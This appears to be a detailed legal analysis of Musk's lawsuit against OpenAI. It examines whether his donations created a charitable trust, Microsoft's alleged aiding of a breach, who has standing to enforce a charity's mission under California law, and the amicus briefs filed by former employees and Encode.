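| August 2017 | Musk heard about a proposed corporate structure and replied, "Please encourage them to go start a company" | Shows that he objected to the proposal |
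| September 2017 | Musk refused to give more without a firm commitment to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic" about it | Connects the money to the nonprofit form |

Musk also submitted his posts on X from 2023 and 2024, in which he complained that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They are poor evidence of what he intended when he gave the money years earlier.

Musk made his funding depend on OpenAI's legal form only in the September 2017 exchange. By then he had stopped his quarterly payments, which totaled about $25 million. A donor can't normally add a condition to a completed gift, so for that money Musk had to rely on the earlier, vaguer messages.

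Musk had a better argument that his rent payments came with a condition, because they continued after his ultimatum and Altman's reassurance. OpenAI could answer that rent has an obvious purpose, office space, and that it used the money for that. The judge did not separate the payments this way in either of her rulings on the trust.

Musk also counted his time, advice, reputation and several Tesla cars as contributions. OpenAI replied that a trust needs property, and advice and effort are not property. The cars had gone to the four employees Musk chose, so even if the cars were a restricted gift, OpenAI had followed his instructions.

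### Whether OpenAI accepted any terms

OpenAI argued that the donations were unrestricted, because its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts and Musk, who had access to them, never objected. This is fair evidence that OpenAI did not think it had made a special arrangement with him, but weaker evidence against the particular terms he alleged. The tax instructions that OpenAI cited define a restriction as something more specific than the limits in a charity's founding documents. OpenAI's original certificate already covered open source and charitable purposes, so an accountant might have seen nothing extra to report even if Musk had insisted on both.

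The way Musk donated also made his conditions harder to prove. He gave mostly through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund can recommend which charities should receive the money, but the fund owns it and doesn't have to follow the recommendation. His earliest gifts went through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. OpenAI argued that these organisations were the real donors, that they had attached no restrictions, and that Musk had no power to attach any.

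The judge treated Musk as the settlor even though his gifts had gone through intermediaries, but his right to sue as a donor raised further questions. He had recommended the gifts, the funds had made them, and nobody had identified a case in which the funds did not follow his recommendation. Giving through intermediaries still left a gap in his evidence. If the payments arrived without written restrictions, as OpenAI maintained, any terms had to come from what Musk and the other founders had said to each other.

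Musk had some evidence on this point. Altman and Brockman reassured him about the nonprofit when he threatened to stop donating, and he testified that he agreed to continue once he understood that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued". The reassurances seem more like a response to a donor's condition than general publicity. It is less clear from them whether either man thought he was accepting a permanent legal duty.

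### Whether the purpose included remaining a nonprofit

The founders agreed early on that OpenAI's technology "would be owned by the foundation", according to FindLaw's text of the January order. This is among Musk's best evidence because it concerns who would own the technology, not just whom it would benefit. The judge noted that even in the 2017 talks, Musk insisted that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

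Musk's own behaviour is the main evidence against a trust. PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyer asked him at trial about emails from before the founding in which he discussed whether an ordinary for-profit company would be better. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) describes later doubts, quoting a 2016 email to a colleague at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, in which he wrote that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". He thought the nonprofit lacked urgency and was falling behind DeepMind. He was making the quarterly gifts that same year.

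When Musk sought majority control of a for-profit arm in 2017, he thought his share should reflect his position as OpenAI's biggest financial backer, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, he called the car company "its cash cow".

This evidence makes it harder to believe that Musk gave on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit permanently. His plans would also have been difficult to reconcile with the trust he later alleged, since folding a charity's technology into Tesla would have served Tesla's shareholders. But the evidence doesn't prove that his gifts were unrestricted, because a donor can insist on a condition and later discuss changing it with the people who agreed to it. Musk could also argue that he wanted a say in any for-profit venture because the others could not create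 one without him.

### Whether OpenAI broke the terms

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum. He told the jury that a museum may open a gift shop, but the shop "can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos", The Next Web reported. The comparison was shrewd because Molo conceded with it that a charity can own a business. Musk then had to argue only that OpenAI had moved too much out of the nonprofit when it transferred nearly all of its intellectual property and its whole staff, not that every for-profit subsidiary was a breach.

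OpenAI could reply that the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary throughout and used it to raise money for the mission. The strength of that reply depends on what Musk's alleged term, "remain a nonprofit", meant. OpenAI arguably kept to the term if it required only that a charity stay in charge, but the 2019 transfer broke the term if the charity itself had to own the technology.

The evidence on open source is more direct. Under its 2019 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI gave the company an exclusive licence to commercialise one of its models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source the model. In September 2020, after it was reported that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". If he donated on the condition that OpenAI would open-source everything, these licences breached that condition.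 But if his condition was no stricter than the certificate's loose wording on open-sourcing, OpenAI could easily argue that it had complied.

### The "toss-up" ruling of March 2025

When Musk asked for an injunction against the conversion, the judge had the emails and the parties' arguments but no trial testimony. She found evidence on both sides of the trust question and called Musk's chance of success "a toss-up", but an injunction normally requires the plaintiff to be likely to win.

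She then made the rest of the test depend on whether the gifts had created a trust. If they had, she wrote, "preventing or remedying breach would be in the public interest", and the balance of hardship would favour Musk. Altman and Brockman had said at the start that they would not use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so temporarily holding them to the existing structure would not be unfair, as long as the trial came quickly. On irreparable harm, she agreed that serious damage occurs when a nonprofit uses public money, in this case tax relief on donations, to turn itself into a for-profit.

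These remarks are consistent with the refusal, because the judge could be confident about what should follow from a trust while unsure whether one existed. The public has an interest in making trustees keep their duties, but somebody first has to show that a duty exists.

Her reasoning is thin, though, on an alternative test for injunctions. Under this test, federal courts in the western states can grant an injunction on a weaker case if it raises "serious questions" and the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiff. She described the test at the start of her order but did not apply it separately to the trust claim. A toss-up might well meet the first condition, and she had said that the hardship would favour Musk if a trust existed.

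### The dispute over how to read the ruling

Musk lost the motion, but some observers thought the ruling was a bigger problem for OpenAI than for him. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, saw it as a strong sign that the judge would be inclined to block the conversion if she found that a trust existed. He also reported that Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, had called the ruling "a big win" for Musk. Part of Dorff's reasoning was that a pending trial would get in the way of the conversion, and that directors who went ahead might be personally liable if a court later ruled it illegal.

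Some opponents of the conversion read the order as a signal from the judge that the conversion was probably unlawful and that the only real doubt was whether Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. On that reading, an attorney general, who clearly has standing, would have an excellent case.

The judge called it a toss-up whether a trust existed. In a footnote, she found Musk's standing sufficient for the time being and refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing. The two issues overlap, because Musk's standing came from his position as the person who had allegedly created the trust, but her doubt was about the trust itself. She qualified all her comments on the public interest with the words "if a trust was indeed created".

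The ruling was therefore a poor guide to how an attorney general would fare, because an attorney general could rely on the purposes in OpenAI's certificate and would not need to prove that Musk's gifts had special terms. The judge quoted the certificate, and she offered an early trial partly because of the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred". Both suggest that she took the objections to the conversion seriously, but she did not find it unlawful.

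Meyer also quoted a more sceptical expert, Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School, who argued that without a binding contract, a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit. She compared Musk to a parent who has no say in whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. Her argument is right about an ordinary donation, but a charitable trust can bind a recipient without a contract, so the comparison holds only if Musk did not create a trust.

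### Why the question went to trial

OpenAI again challenged the claim that Musk's donations created a charitable trust in October 2025, this time with evidence from discovery. Its lawyers argued that Musk had made gifts for general purposes, and that every "restriction" his side could name already appeared in OpenAI's certificate, its Charter or other public documents. All donors expect a charity to follow its stated purposes, they argued, so if that expectation were enough to create a trust, almost no gift would be unrestricted.

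The judge answered this argument in January 2026 by reasoning that a gift to support medical research at a research hospital creates a trust, even though research is central to what the hospital does. A donor's purpose can therefore match the recipient's existing mission and still create a trust. She thought this was also true of a condition that OpenAI, already a nonprofit with open-source aims, "remain that way".

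That settled the law for the purposes of the trial, but the judge found a genuine factual dispute about whether Musk had attached the two terms, so the claim went ahead. Elsewhere in the order, she wrote that his account had "some factual support".

The hospital example only partly fits Musk's case. Money given for medical research can't pay for a new car park, so the donor has limited how the hospital may spend it. A condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit instead restricts what kind of organisation it may be, perhaps forever, in return for a gift that made up less than a third of its early donations. An appeals court could agree that a donor's purpose may match a charity's mission and still hesitate to give one donor that much influence over the charity's future.

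Musk's lawyers answered OpenAI's argument differently, saying that the rule on general gifts applied to donations from the public and not to gifts from a charity's founders. The judge called this theory "novel, and unsupported" and did not rely on it.

Her reasoning would be more useful to a donor who gave an AI laboratory money for safety research and said so in writing, because that gift would closely resemble one for medical research. Even then, the trust would cover only the donated money and would not oblige the laboratory to run the rest of its business safely. Musk made no such claim. His emails came closest to mentioning safety in April 2016, when he called it wise to approach AI "with caution".

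### Microsoft's alleged help

Microsoft might also be liable for helping Altman, Brockman and OpenAI if they had breached a duty to Musk. Under California law, someone who aids a breach of duty is liable if they actually know that the conduct is a breach and substantially assist it. Microsoft had supplied billions of dollars, and its motion for summary judgment focused on what it knew.

Musk's best documentary evidence was a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in hardware for training AI, and Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

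The judge also cited notes of a Microsoft meeting in October 2020. According to the notes, one participant did not want "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" what was presumably OpenAI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". The judge added that Microsoft executives knew about OpenAI's mission, Musk's role as a major donor, and the later plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

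Microsoft had a reasonable defence. There may have been no testimony that anyone had told it about duties to Musk, and OpenAI's application for tax exemption did not mention any agreement with him. Microsoft also received assurances in the 2019, 2021 and 2023 investment and development agreements that the deals would not break any obligation to a third party.

The judge held that this evidence contradicted Musk's account but did not resolve the dispute, so the claim could go to trial. She acknowledged that a "vague suspicion of wrongdoing" is not enough for liability, and Scott's email is arguably close to that. He was guessing how donors would feel about a different venture, a year before OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. Musk had stronger evidence that Microsoft expected him to object than that it knew of a legal duty to him. At trial, Nadella testified that Musk had never contacted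 him to say Microsoft's investments violated any special terms, according to Quartz (2026).

### What witnesses said about restrictions

Without a gift agreement, Musk could still use the trial to show that his donations came with specific restrictions. OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe such restrictions, and none did, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The witnesses included Jared Birchall, Musk's financial adviser; Sam Teller, his chief of staff; and Shivon Zilis, who advised him and also sat on OpenAI's board. Reece, a blogger, called this "really the whole case".

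The testimony was damaging because these people worked closely with Musk and were well placed to know if he had made his gifts conditional. Birchall also testified that he thought "a for-profit asking for donations wasn't realistic" when he reviewed the terms of OpenAI's planned for-profit arm, but that he never discussed the document with Musk, Courthouse News reported. His reaction suggests that the plan seemed inconsistent with charitable giving, though not that it broke a term of Musk's earlier gifts.

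The lawyers asked about specific restrictions, but the legal test was broader. The judge had already ruled that a purpose could be broad and could match OpenAI's own mission. A witness might truthfully say they knew of no specific restriction and still believe that Musk had given the money to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

Musk's testimony left open whether his donations created a charitable trust. He said he had meant them purely for a charitable purpose and that Altman had assured him there would be no conversion, Quartz reported. The assurance helps his case. But every donor to a charity has a charitable purpose, so that part of his testimony fits OpenAI's account of a general gift equally well.

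In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk was claiming "perpetual rights over OpenAI" based on conditions he had never attached to his donations. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, she said no testimony or document showed any restriction, or any commitment by OpenAI's leaders to remain a nonprofit. Her claim about restrictions was better supported than her claim about commitments, given the reassurances of 2017.

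The case ended on the time limit for filing suit, so no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Microsoft knowingly helped. Those questions would matter again only if an appeals court revived the case.

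## Who may sue over a charity's mission

Even if Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, he could enforce it only if he had standing, the right to bring the claim. Standing is rarely hard to show in an ordinary lawsuit, because the person suing is the one who lost money or got hurt. When a charity's directors abandon its mission, the people harmed are those it exists to help, and OpenAI's stated purpose is to benefit "all of humanity".

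### Why the state usually acts for the public

California's leading case is about the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons. Since 1914 it had trained osteopaths, doctors who especially emphasize muscles, bones and manipulative treatment. In 1961 most of its trustees set out to turn it into a conventional medical school, and they removed "osteopathic" from its name. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and decided it would not harm the public interest. He declined to sue and argued that nobody else could.

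Traynor (1964) explained in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* that the attorney general has this role because the beneficiaries of a charitable trust are "ordinarily indefinite". Usually nobody is both able to represent them properly and willing to sue, so attorneys general have sued on the public's behalf since the early common law. Restricting who can sue also protects charities from "harassing litigation", which they would have to pay for out of their donations.

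Traynor, writing for the California Supreme Court, nevertheless let the three trustees sue. He reasoned that an attorney general has many other duties and may not hear about wrongdoing, or may not know the charity well enough to see why it matters. The attorney general in this case had also applied the wrong test. He had asked whether the change would hurt the public, when he should have asked whether the college was using its assets for the purposes it had received them for.

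That distinction is clear for a college of osteopathy, because its donors did not pay for a conventional medical school, even a good one. It is much less clear for OpenAI, because its purpose is itself a public benefit and its directors can describe almost any useful product as part of the mission.

The attorney general's workload has grown since 1964. Guerrero (2023) reported in *Turner v. Victoria* that more than 110,000 charities were registered in California, with over $850 billion in assets. The attorney general told the court in that case that he could not "work alone", but he still has "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts under Government Code section 12598.

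### The people listed in sections 5142 and 5233

Older California statutes named only the attorney general as able to sue a charity for straying from its purposes. In 1978 the legislature replaced them with statutes that name more possible plaintiffs. Corporations Code section 5142 covers breaches of a charitable trust, and section 5233 covers self-dealing, which means a transaction by the charity in which one of its directors has a material financial interest, with three exceptions.

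| Who wants to sue | Breach of charitable trust (section 5142) | Self-dealing (section 5233) |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| A person with relator status | Yes | Yes |
| The charity itself | Yes | Yes |
| A member, in the charity's name | Yes | Yes |
| An officer of the charity | Yes | Yes |
| A director of the charity | Yes | Yes |
| A person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets | Yes | No |
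| The attorney general's part in a private suit | Must receive notice and may join | Must be a party |

Relator status is an attorney general's permission for a private person to sue in the state's place. Musk applied for it, and California's attorney general refused.

A member's suit is "derivative", meaning the member sues over a wrong done to the charity, and any money recovered goes to the charity. The member must have belonged to the charity at the time of the disputed transaction and must either have asked the board to act or explain why they did not. A reversionary interest is a right to get property back, for example if the charity breaks a condition of the gift.

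Neither list includes employees, customers, competitors, the general public, or donors as such. A separate provision, section 5223, lets a court remove a charity's director for fraud, dishonesty or gross abuse of authority, but only at the request of another director, a group of members or the attorney general. That restriction was a possible obstacle to Musk's request that the court remove Altman.

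Standing under section 5142 does not guarantee a useful result either. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, the court can't cancel a contract under this section unless everyone who signed it is a party to the case and cancelling it would be fair. It also can't cancel the contract if any of them paid in good faith without knowing about the trust's restrictions. An investor who didn't know of any promise to a donor could therefore keep its deal.

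### The standing rulings in Musk's case

Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on standing several times, mostly in her March 2025 injunction order. Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis was a co-plaintiff on some of the claims.

| Date | Plaintiff and claim | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | Musk: breach of charitable trust | Accepted | He was the alleged settlor, and the "modern trend" is to let settlors sue |
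| 4 March 2025 | Musk and Zilis: self-dealing | Refused | Neither was a current member, director or officer, and neither had relator status |
| 4 March 2025 | Musk: alleged pact to keep investors away from rivals | Refused | He was not xAI and showed no competitive injury of his own |
| 4 March 2025 | Plaintiffs: people with roles at both OpenAI and Microsoft | Refused | Both people had left their OpenAI positions before the plaintiffs made the claim |
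| 1 May 2025 | Musk and Zilis: derivative claims for breach of duty to the nonprofit | Refused | Same reason as for self-dealing |
| 1 May 2025 | Musk: federal false advertising | Refused | He was not xAI and showed no injury as a customer |
| 15 January 2026 | Musk: breach of charitable trust | Accepted again | He was the alleged settlor, and giving through intermediaries did not end his interest |

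Musk and Zilis had tried to satisfy section 5233 by bringing in the attorney general. When he did not answer their request to join as a plaintiff, they named him as a defendant. This could not help them, because they also had to be on the list of people who may sue. Both had once been members, but the judge held that past membership was "insufficient as a matter of law". In May, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed their derivative claims in two sentences that referred to that ruling.

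According to the complaint, Zilis was a member from March 2019 to March 2023, a period that includes Microsoft's first three investments. She could probably have challenged them while she was still a member, but she joined the lawsuit in November 2024, more than a year and a half after she left. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI's leaders had engaged in self-dealing, because the plaintiffs who raised the issue lacked standing.

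### Whether a settlor may enforce a charitable trust

Musk's charitable trust claim survived because the judge accepted him as the settlor, or donor. Authorities disagree about whether a settlor can sue. The two most recent editions of the Restatement of Trusts give opposite answers.

Under section 391 of the Restatement (Second), from 1959, the attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a "special interest" may enforce a charitable trust, but the settlor and the settlor's heirs may not. Under section 94 of the Restatement (Third), from 2012, a settlor may sue.

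The older rule follows from the idea that a gift is final. Under the common law, a donor who had completed a gift could not sue over its terms "unless he or she had expressly reserved the right to do so", according to CALI's legal casebook *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*. In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, a New York court let a donor's widow sue to enforce the terms of her late husband's gift to a hospital. A dissenting judge took the older view and thought that the family's interest had ended with the gift, since the last of the money had reached the hospital about twelve years before she sued.

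The newer rule is more practical because a donor knows what the charity promised and may care enough to pay for a lawsuit when the attorney general has no time for one. The Restatement (Third) is intended to honour "reasonable expectations of settlors and the donor public" and to improve enforcement. But charities could face constant complaints. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on California's rules, describes a tension between making charities respect their donors' purposes and protecting them from suits by "any minor donor".

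States that let donors sue have not seen "a flood of vexatious lawsuits", according to *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century* (McLaughlin, 2025). This is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry that donor standing leads to such lawsuits, although the cost of litigation probably keeps most donors out of court whatever the rule. States still differ on who may sue. A 2025 bill analysed by the Florida Senate would give the state's attorney general exclusive authority to represent the public and most people with a special interest in a charitable trust.

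### Which rule California follows

In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the newer rule. A federal court deciding a question of state law must apply the law as it is, without predicting changes. The Restatement (Third) calls settlor standing "a departure" from tradition. OpenAI also relied on a sentence in *Holt* that requires anyone objecting to the use of trust property to be a trustee or a beneficiary, or to have "some reversionary interest". Musk had told the court that he had no right to get his money back.

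In her January 2026 order, as published by FindLaw, the judge replied that California courts treat the Restatement (Third) as an update of the Restatement (Second), and that nobody had shown they must adopt it phrase by phrase. She also cited Traynor's remark in *Holt* about the "interest of donors" who gave for particular purposes, and the 2005 case in which a foundation sued over its professorship at UCLA. In her view, Musk also had a "special interest" in the trust. This adds little to the first ground, because every settlor has a special interest under the newer Restatement.

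The judge's precedents give her only partial support. Traynor mentioned donors to explain why a charity must stick to its purposes, but the people he allowed to sue were trustees, and he cited the edition of the Restatement that does not let settlors sue. The UCLA court had found a conditional contract, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Standing to Sue to Enforce Terms of Donation* notes, so it did not need its remarks about trusts to reach the result. The judge also relied on a dispute within Narcotics Anonymous, in which the *Ruling on Appeal* (2022) rejected a regional group's attempt to enforce a trust because the group was not the settlor and the trust was revocable. That court had no reason to decide whether the settlor of a charitable trust could sue.

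The precedents OpenAI cited have gaps too. OpenAI said the UCLA donor could sue only because the money would revert if the university broke the terms, but the judge pointed out that the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor. OpenAI also quoted a statement, originally from *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007), that it is "well established" that a settlor with no reversionary interest cannot sue. The settlor in that case won, though he had written terms allowing him to sue, which Musk did not. According to LexPlug's *Patton v. Sherwood*, the court held that it was enough that the trust document let him object to the accounts and sue for breach.

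None of these decisions settles whether a donor who kept no rights in writing may enforce a charitable trust in California. The trial judge's answer is reasonable given the direction of the law, but a higher court could disagree.

### Gifts through intermediary funds

OpenAI separately argued that Musk had no legal interest left in his donations by the time the money reached OpenAI. It said that by giving through YC.org and donor-advised funds, he had given up control of the money in return for an immediate tax deduction.

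This was partly an argument about Article III of the US Constitution, under which federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a real injury of his own. OpenAI relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a donor could not sue his donor-advised fund for charging excessive fees. OpenAI added that no court had ever allowed someone who gave through such a fund to sue the charity that eventually received the money.

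Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that OpenAI had stretched *Pinkert* "too far". Pinkert had sued the fund itself over a side issue, whereas Musk was suing the charity for misusing the gift. Musk had also used his right to advise on grants to send money to OpenAI, while Pinkert had no such right over the money that went to fees. The trial judge in *Pinkert* had distinguished the case of a donor who "gave a restricted gift and sued to enforce the restriction". Gonzalez Rogers worried that OpenAI's rule would leave many charitable trusts without anyone to enforce them.

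Her practical concern is a strong one, because many wealthy people give this way and think of themselves as the donor. The comparison with a restricted gift is weaker, since it assumes what Musk still had to prove. His agreements with the funds described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable". It is hard to see how a condition that Musk discussed privately with Altman applied to money that someone else owned and paid. The judge said that he had "retained the right to advise the charitable trust", but the documents she cited gave him a right to advise the funds, not OpenAI.

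### A Delaware corporation in California

The nonprofit is headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware. Under the "internal affairs" doctrine, only one state, normally the state of incorporation, regulates relations between a corporation, its directors and its members. OpenAI therefore argued that Musk could not use California's section 5142.

OpenAI also argued that the wording of section 5142 excludes out-of-state corporations. The section applies to a "corporation", which California's code defines as a nonprofit organised under California law, with exceptions that OpenAI said did not apply. Legislators usually said so when they wanted to cover out-of-state corporations. OpenAI told the judge that no court had ever applied section 5142 to one.

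The judge wrote in a footnote that the doctrine does not apply when another state has "a more significant relationship" to the parties and the transaction. She noted that OpenAI had collected its charitable assets in California, operated there and allegedly broken its duties there. She concluded that Musk had standing under section 5142 because of his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest".

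This answers the argument about the internal affairs doctrine but not the one about the definition. The statute also requires a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest", and Musk had given up his contract claim three months earlier, so his common-law standing as a settlor is a safer basis for the ruling than the statute. In March 2025, the judge had applied section 5233 to the same Delaware corporation without discussing the issue.

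If a higher court accepted OpenAI's reading, no one could use section 5142 to sue the nonprofit, including its own directors. They would have to rely on the older common-law rule in *Holt* or find a right to sue in Delaware law, which might be less generous to a founder who donated. OpenAI quoted *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, under which such a founder gives money "outright to the corporation to be used for its corporate purposes". That describes an ordinary donation, with no separate trust for the founder to enforce.

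### Who could sue over a broken safety promise

Suppose OpenAI promised to test every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, then skipped the tests to get ahead of a competitor, and the nonprofit's directors allowed it. An attorney general could sue without having suffered any loss. Whether a private person could sue would depend mainly on their position in the nonprofit or the terms of any gift they had made to it.

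A current director of the nonprofit would be in the best position to sue. They would not need to have donated anything or been harmed, but they would have to prove that the board had departed from the charity's purposes. In *Holt*, a court could compare the college's old and new curricula to see whether it would still train osteopaths. It would be harder to decide whether releasing an untested model was inconsistent with benefiting humanity, particularly if the other directors had honestly thought the risk acceptable. The broken promise would be useful evidence but would not be enough under section 5142, which covers breach of a trust. The self-dealing rules would help only if a director had a financial interest in a transaction involving the nonprofit.

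A dismissed director could continue a lawsuit but probably not start one. Debra Turner was a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a California charity named after her late partner. She opposed a $15 million settlement with his disinherited son, and in May 2017 she sued the four other directors over it. That November, the four nominated one another for re-election but not her. Two lower courts ruled that she lost standing to sue when she lost her seat on the board.

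In 2023, the California Supreme Court rejected the requirement that directors keep their seats throughout a lawsuit. Chief Justice Guerrero noted that sections 5142 and 5233 allow a director to "bring" an action, while the law for shareholders covers an action "instituted or maintained". If directors had to stay on the board throughout, the people they accused could end the case by voting them out. A director who objected to skipping the safety tests would still need to file before the rest of the board could remove them, which would be difficult for someone who may still hope to persuade their colleagues.

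A large early donor could cite the ruling in Musk's favour, although it does not bind other judges. The donor would have to show that they gave for a specific safety purpose, that OpenAI accepted the gift on that basis, and that skipping the tests broke its terms. Musk's evidence would not have been enough, because the terms he alleged concerned open source and nonprofit status. A donor could secure a right to sue by writing one into the gift agreement, as the settlor in *Patton* did in his trust document.

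The same test would apply to a small donor, since section 94 of the newer Restatement sets no minimum gift. Someone who sent $100 marked "for safety testing" might technically have created a trust of $100. A lawyer would cost far more than that, and a court would probably see the case as the kind of harassment the older rule was meant to prevent. A donor who named no purpose would probably have no claim. The Connecticut Court of Appeals (2021) refused to let people with an alleged special interest sue over a bequest to a school that had closed, because the bequest was an outright gift and not a trust.

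A rival company could sue only over its own losses. The court allowed xAI to argue that OpenAI had discouraged investors from funding xAI, but denied an injunction because xAI's main evidence was three news articles. In the safety-testing example, a rival might claim that OpenAI had won customers by falsely advertising its models as tested, but it would have to prove that the advertising was false and had taken business from it. The rival could also settle for money, leaving the tests undone. If OpenAI had signed one of the "case-by-case agreements" mentioned in the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, the rival could sue for breach of that contract.

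A ChatGPT user is a customer of the for-profit business and has no formal role in the nonprofit. They might argue that they have a special interest as an intended beneficiary of the mission, but courts usually reserve this for members of a small class of beneficiaries, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Enforcement of Charitable Gift Restrictions* explains. Even students can be too remote. In a case included in CALI's casebook, a Connecticut court dismissed a suit by students and alumni donors against Yale. A paying user who subscribed because of a false statement about safety testing could have a false advertising claim under California law, but they would have to show that the statement cost them money.

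A member of the public who fears harm from AI has even weaker grounds to sue. In federal court they would also have to meet the Article III test, which the judge applied in March 2025 to the claim about people with roles at both companies. To get an order against future conduct, a plaintiff must show that the threatened injury is "certainly impending". Someone who thinks an untested model has a small chance of causing a catastrophe can't show this, however serious the catastrophe would be. State courts are not bound by Article III, but this person would still not be on California's list of who may sue.

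A former safety researcher may know more about the skipped tests than any of these people but could not sue to enforce the mission. Employees are not on the list of those who may sue, and since 2019 OpenAI's staff have worked for the for-profit business rather than the nonprofit. A researcher who was also an officer of the nonprofit could sue, but only while still in office, if courts read "officer" as they read "director". Traynor let the osteopathic trustees sue partly because insiders are "in the best position to learn about breaches of trust". That is also true of researchers, but those with no role in the nonprofit can only take their evidence to an attorney general, apply for relator status, or ask a judge to hear them in someone else's case.

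## Briefs from former employees and safety groups

Twelve former OpenAI employees and Encode, a youth-led AI safety group, probably could not have sued over the nonprofit's mission themselves. Instead, they asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to consider their amicus briefs in Musk's case. Both groups opposed the December 2024 restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business. The former employees knew far more about OpenAI than Encode did, but the judge accepted Encode's brief and refused theirs.

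### What an amicus brief can do

An amicus brief contains an argument from someone who is not a party to the case. "Amicus curiae" is Latin for "friend of the court", but most people who file these briefs want one side to win. They can point out a precedent that the parties missed or describe how a ruling would affect people not involved in the case. The judge may use these arguments but doesn't have to respond to them.

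An amicus has no claim of its own, so the court can't award it damages or an injunction. An amicus also can't demand documents, question witnesses or keep a claim going when the parties want to stop. When Musk dropped his fraud claims three days before trial, no amicus could have revived them. Anyone who wants those powers has to become a party, which normally requires a legal interest in the dispute.

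Trial judges decide which amici to hear. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) quoted an earlier ruling that courts usually show "great liberality" in allowing them, and cited a 2020 case in which Gonzalez Rogers herself had allowed amici. Musk consented to the brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Law360 lists a separate opposition from Microsoft among the case filings.

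### Encode's case for an injunction

Encode is a network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It filed its brief on 27 December 2024, the day after OpenAI published its plan to hand control of the business to a public benefit corporation. Encode supported only Musk's request to stop the restructuring and took no position on his antitrust complaints.

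Encode filed its brief while the judge was considering an injunction. The judge had to weigh the public interest in that decision, so Encode could argue about harm to the public without proving anything about Musk's gifts.

Encode's brief began with the dangers of AI, citing a public statement, signed by Altman, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey it cited, 52 per cent of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 per cent felt more excited than concerned. In another poll it cited, 86 per cent of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. These polls are evidence that people were worried, but not that control by a nonprofit would make them safer.

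Encode relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people in charge of a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". OpenAI later cited the same decision against Musk to argue that a founder's donation belongs outright to the corporation. The two arguments are compatible, because directors can owe a duty to a charity's purpose even if a donor has no right to enforce it.

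By contrast, the directors of a public benefit corporation must also consider stockholders' interests, and under Delaware's statute they owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit. Encode wrote that if such a company took control, OpenAI's "fiduciary duty to humanity would evaporate".

Encode was right that the directors would answer to investors, but it overstated how much the law would constrain them. It asked how a company "required to seek a return for investors" could legally stop competing with a rival and help it, as OpenAI promises in the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. The directors of a public benefit corporation could probably reply that doing so served the company's stated purpose, which the law tells them to weigh as well as profit. The bigger danger was that they would also be free to keep competing, and that investors could replace them if they gave up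 too much money.

Encode pointed to another safeguard, described in a text message that Altman sent in October 2022 and OpenAI had recently published. Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode said the restructuring would end this power. The message is good evidence of what Altman believed, but the investors' contracts would be better evidence of the board's powers.

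Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI is a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. OpenAI had warned investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation", because money might not matter much after AGI. Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". If OpenAI believed these statements, Encode reasoned, no buyer could pay the nonprofit enough for the right to decide how AGI was built.

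This argument makes clever use of OpenAI's own words, but a judge would have to treat bold predictions about the future as evidence of what an asset was worth. A simpler argument for the same result is that, if the nonprofit needs control to carry out its purpose, its directors have a reason to refuse a sale at any price.

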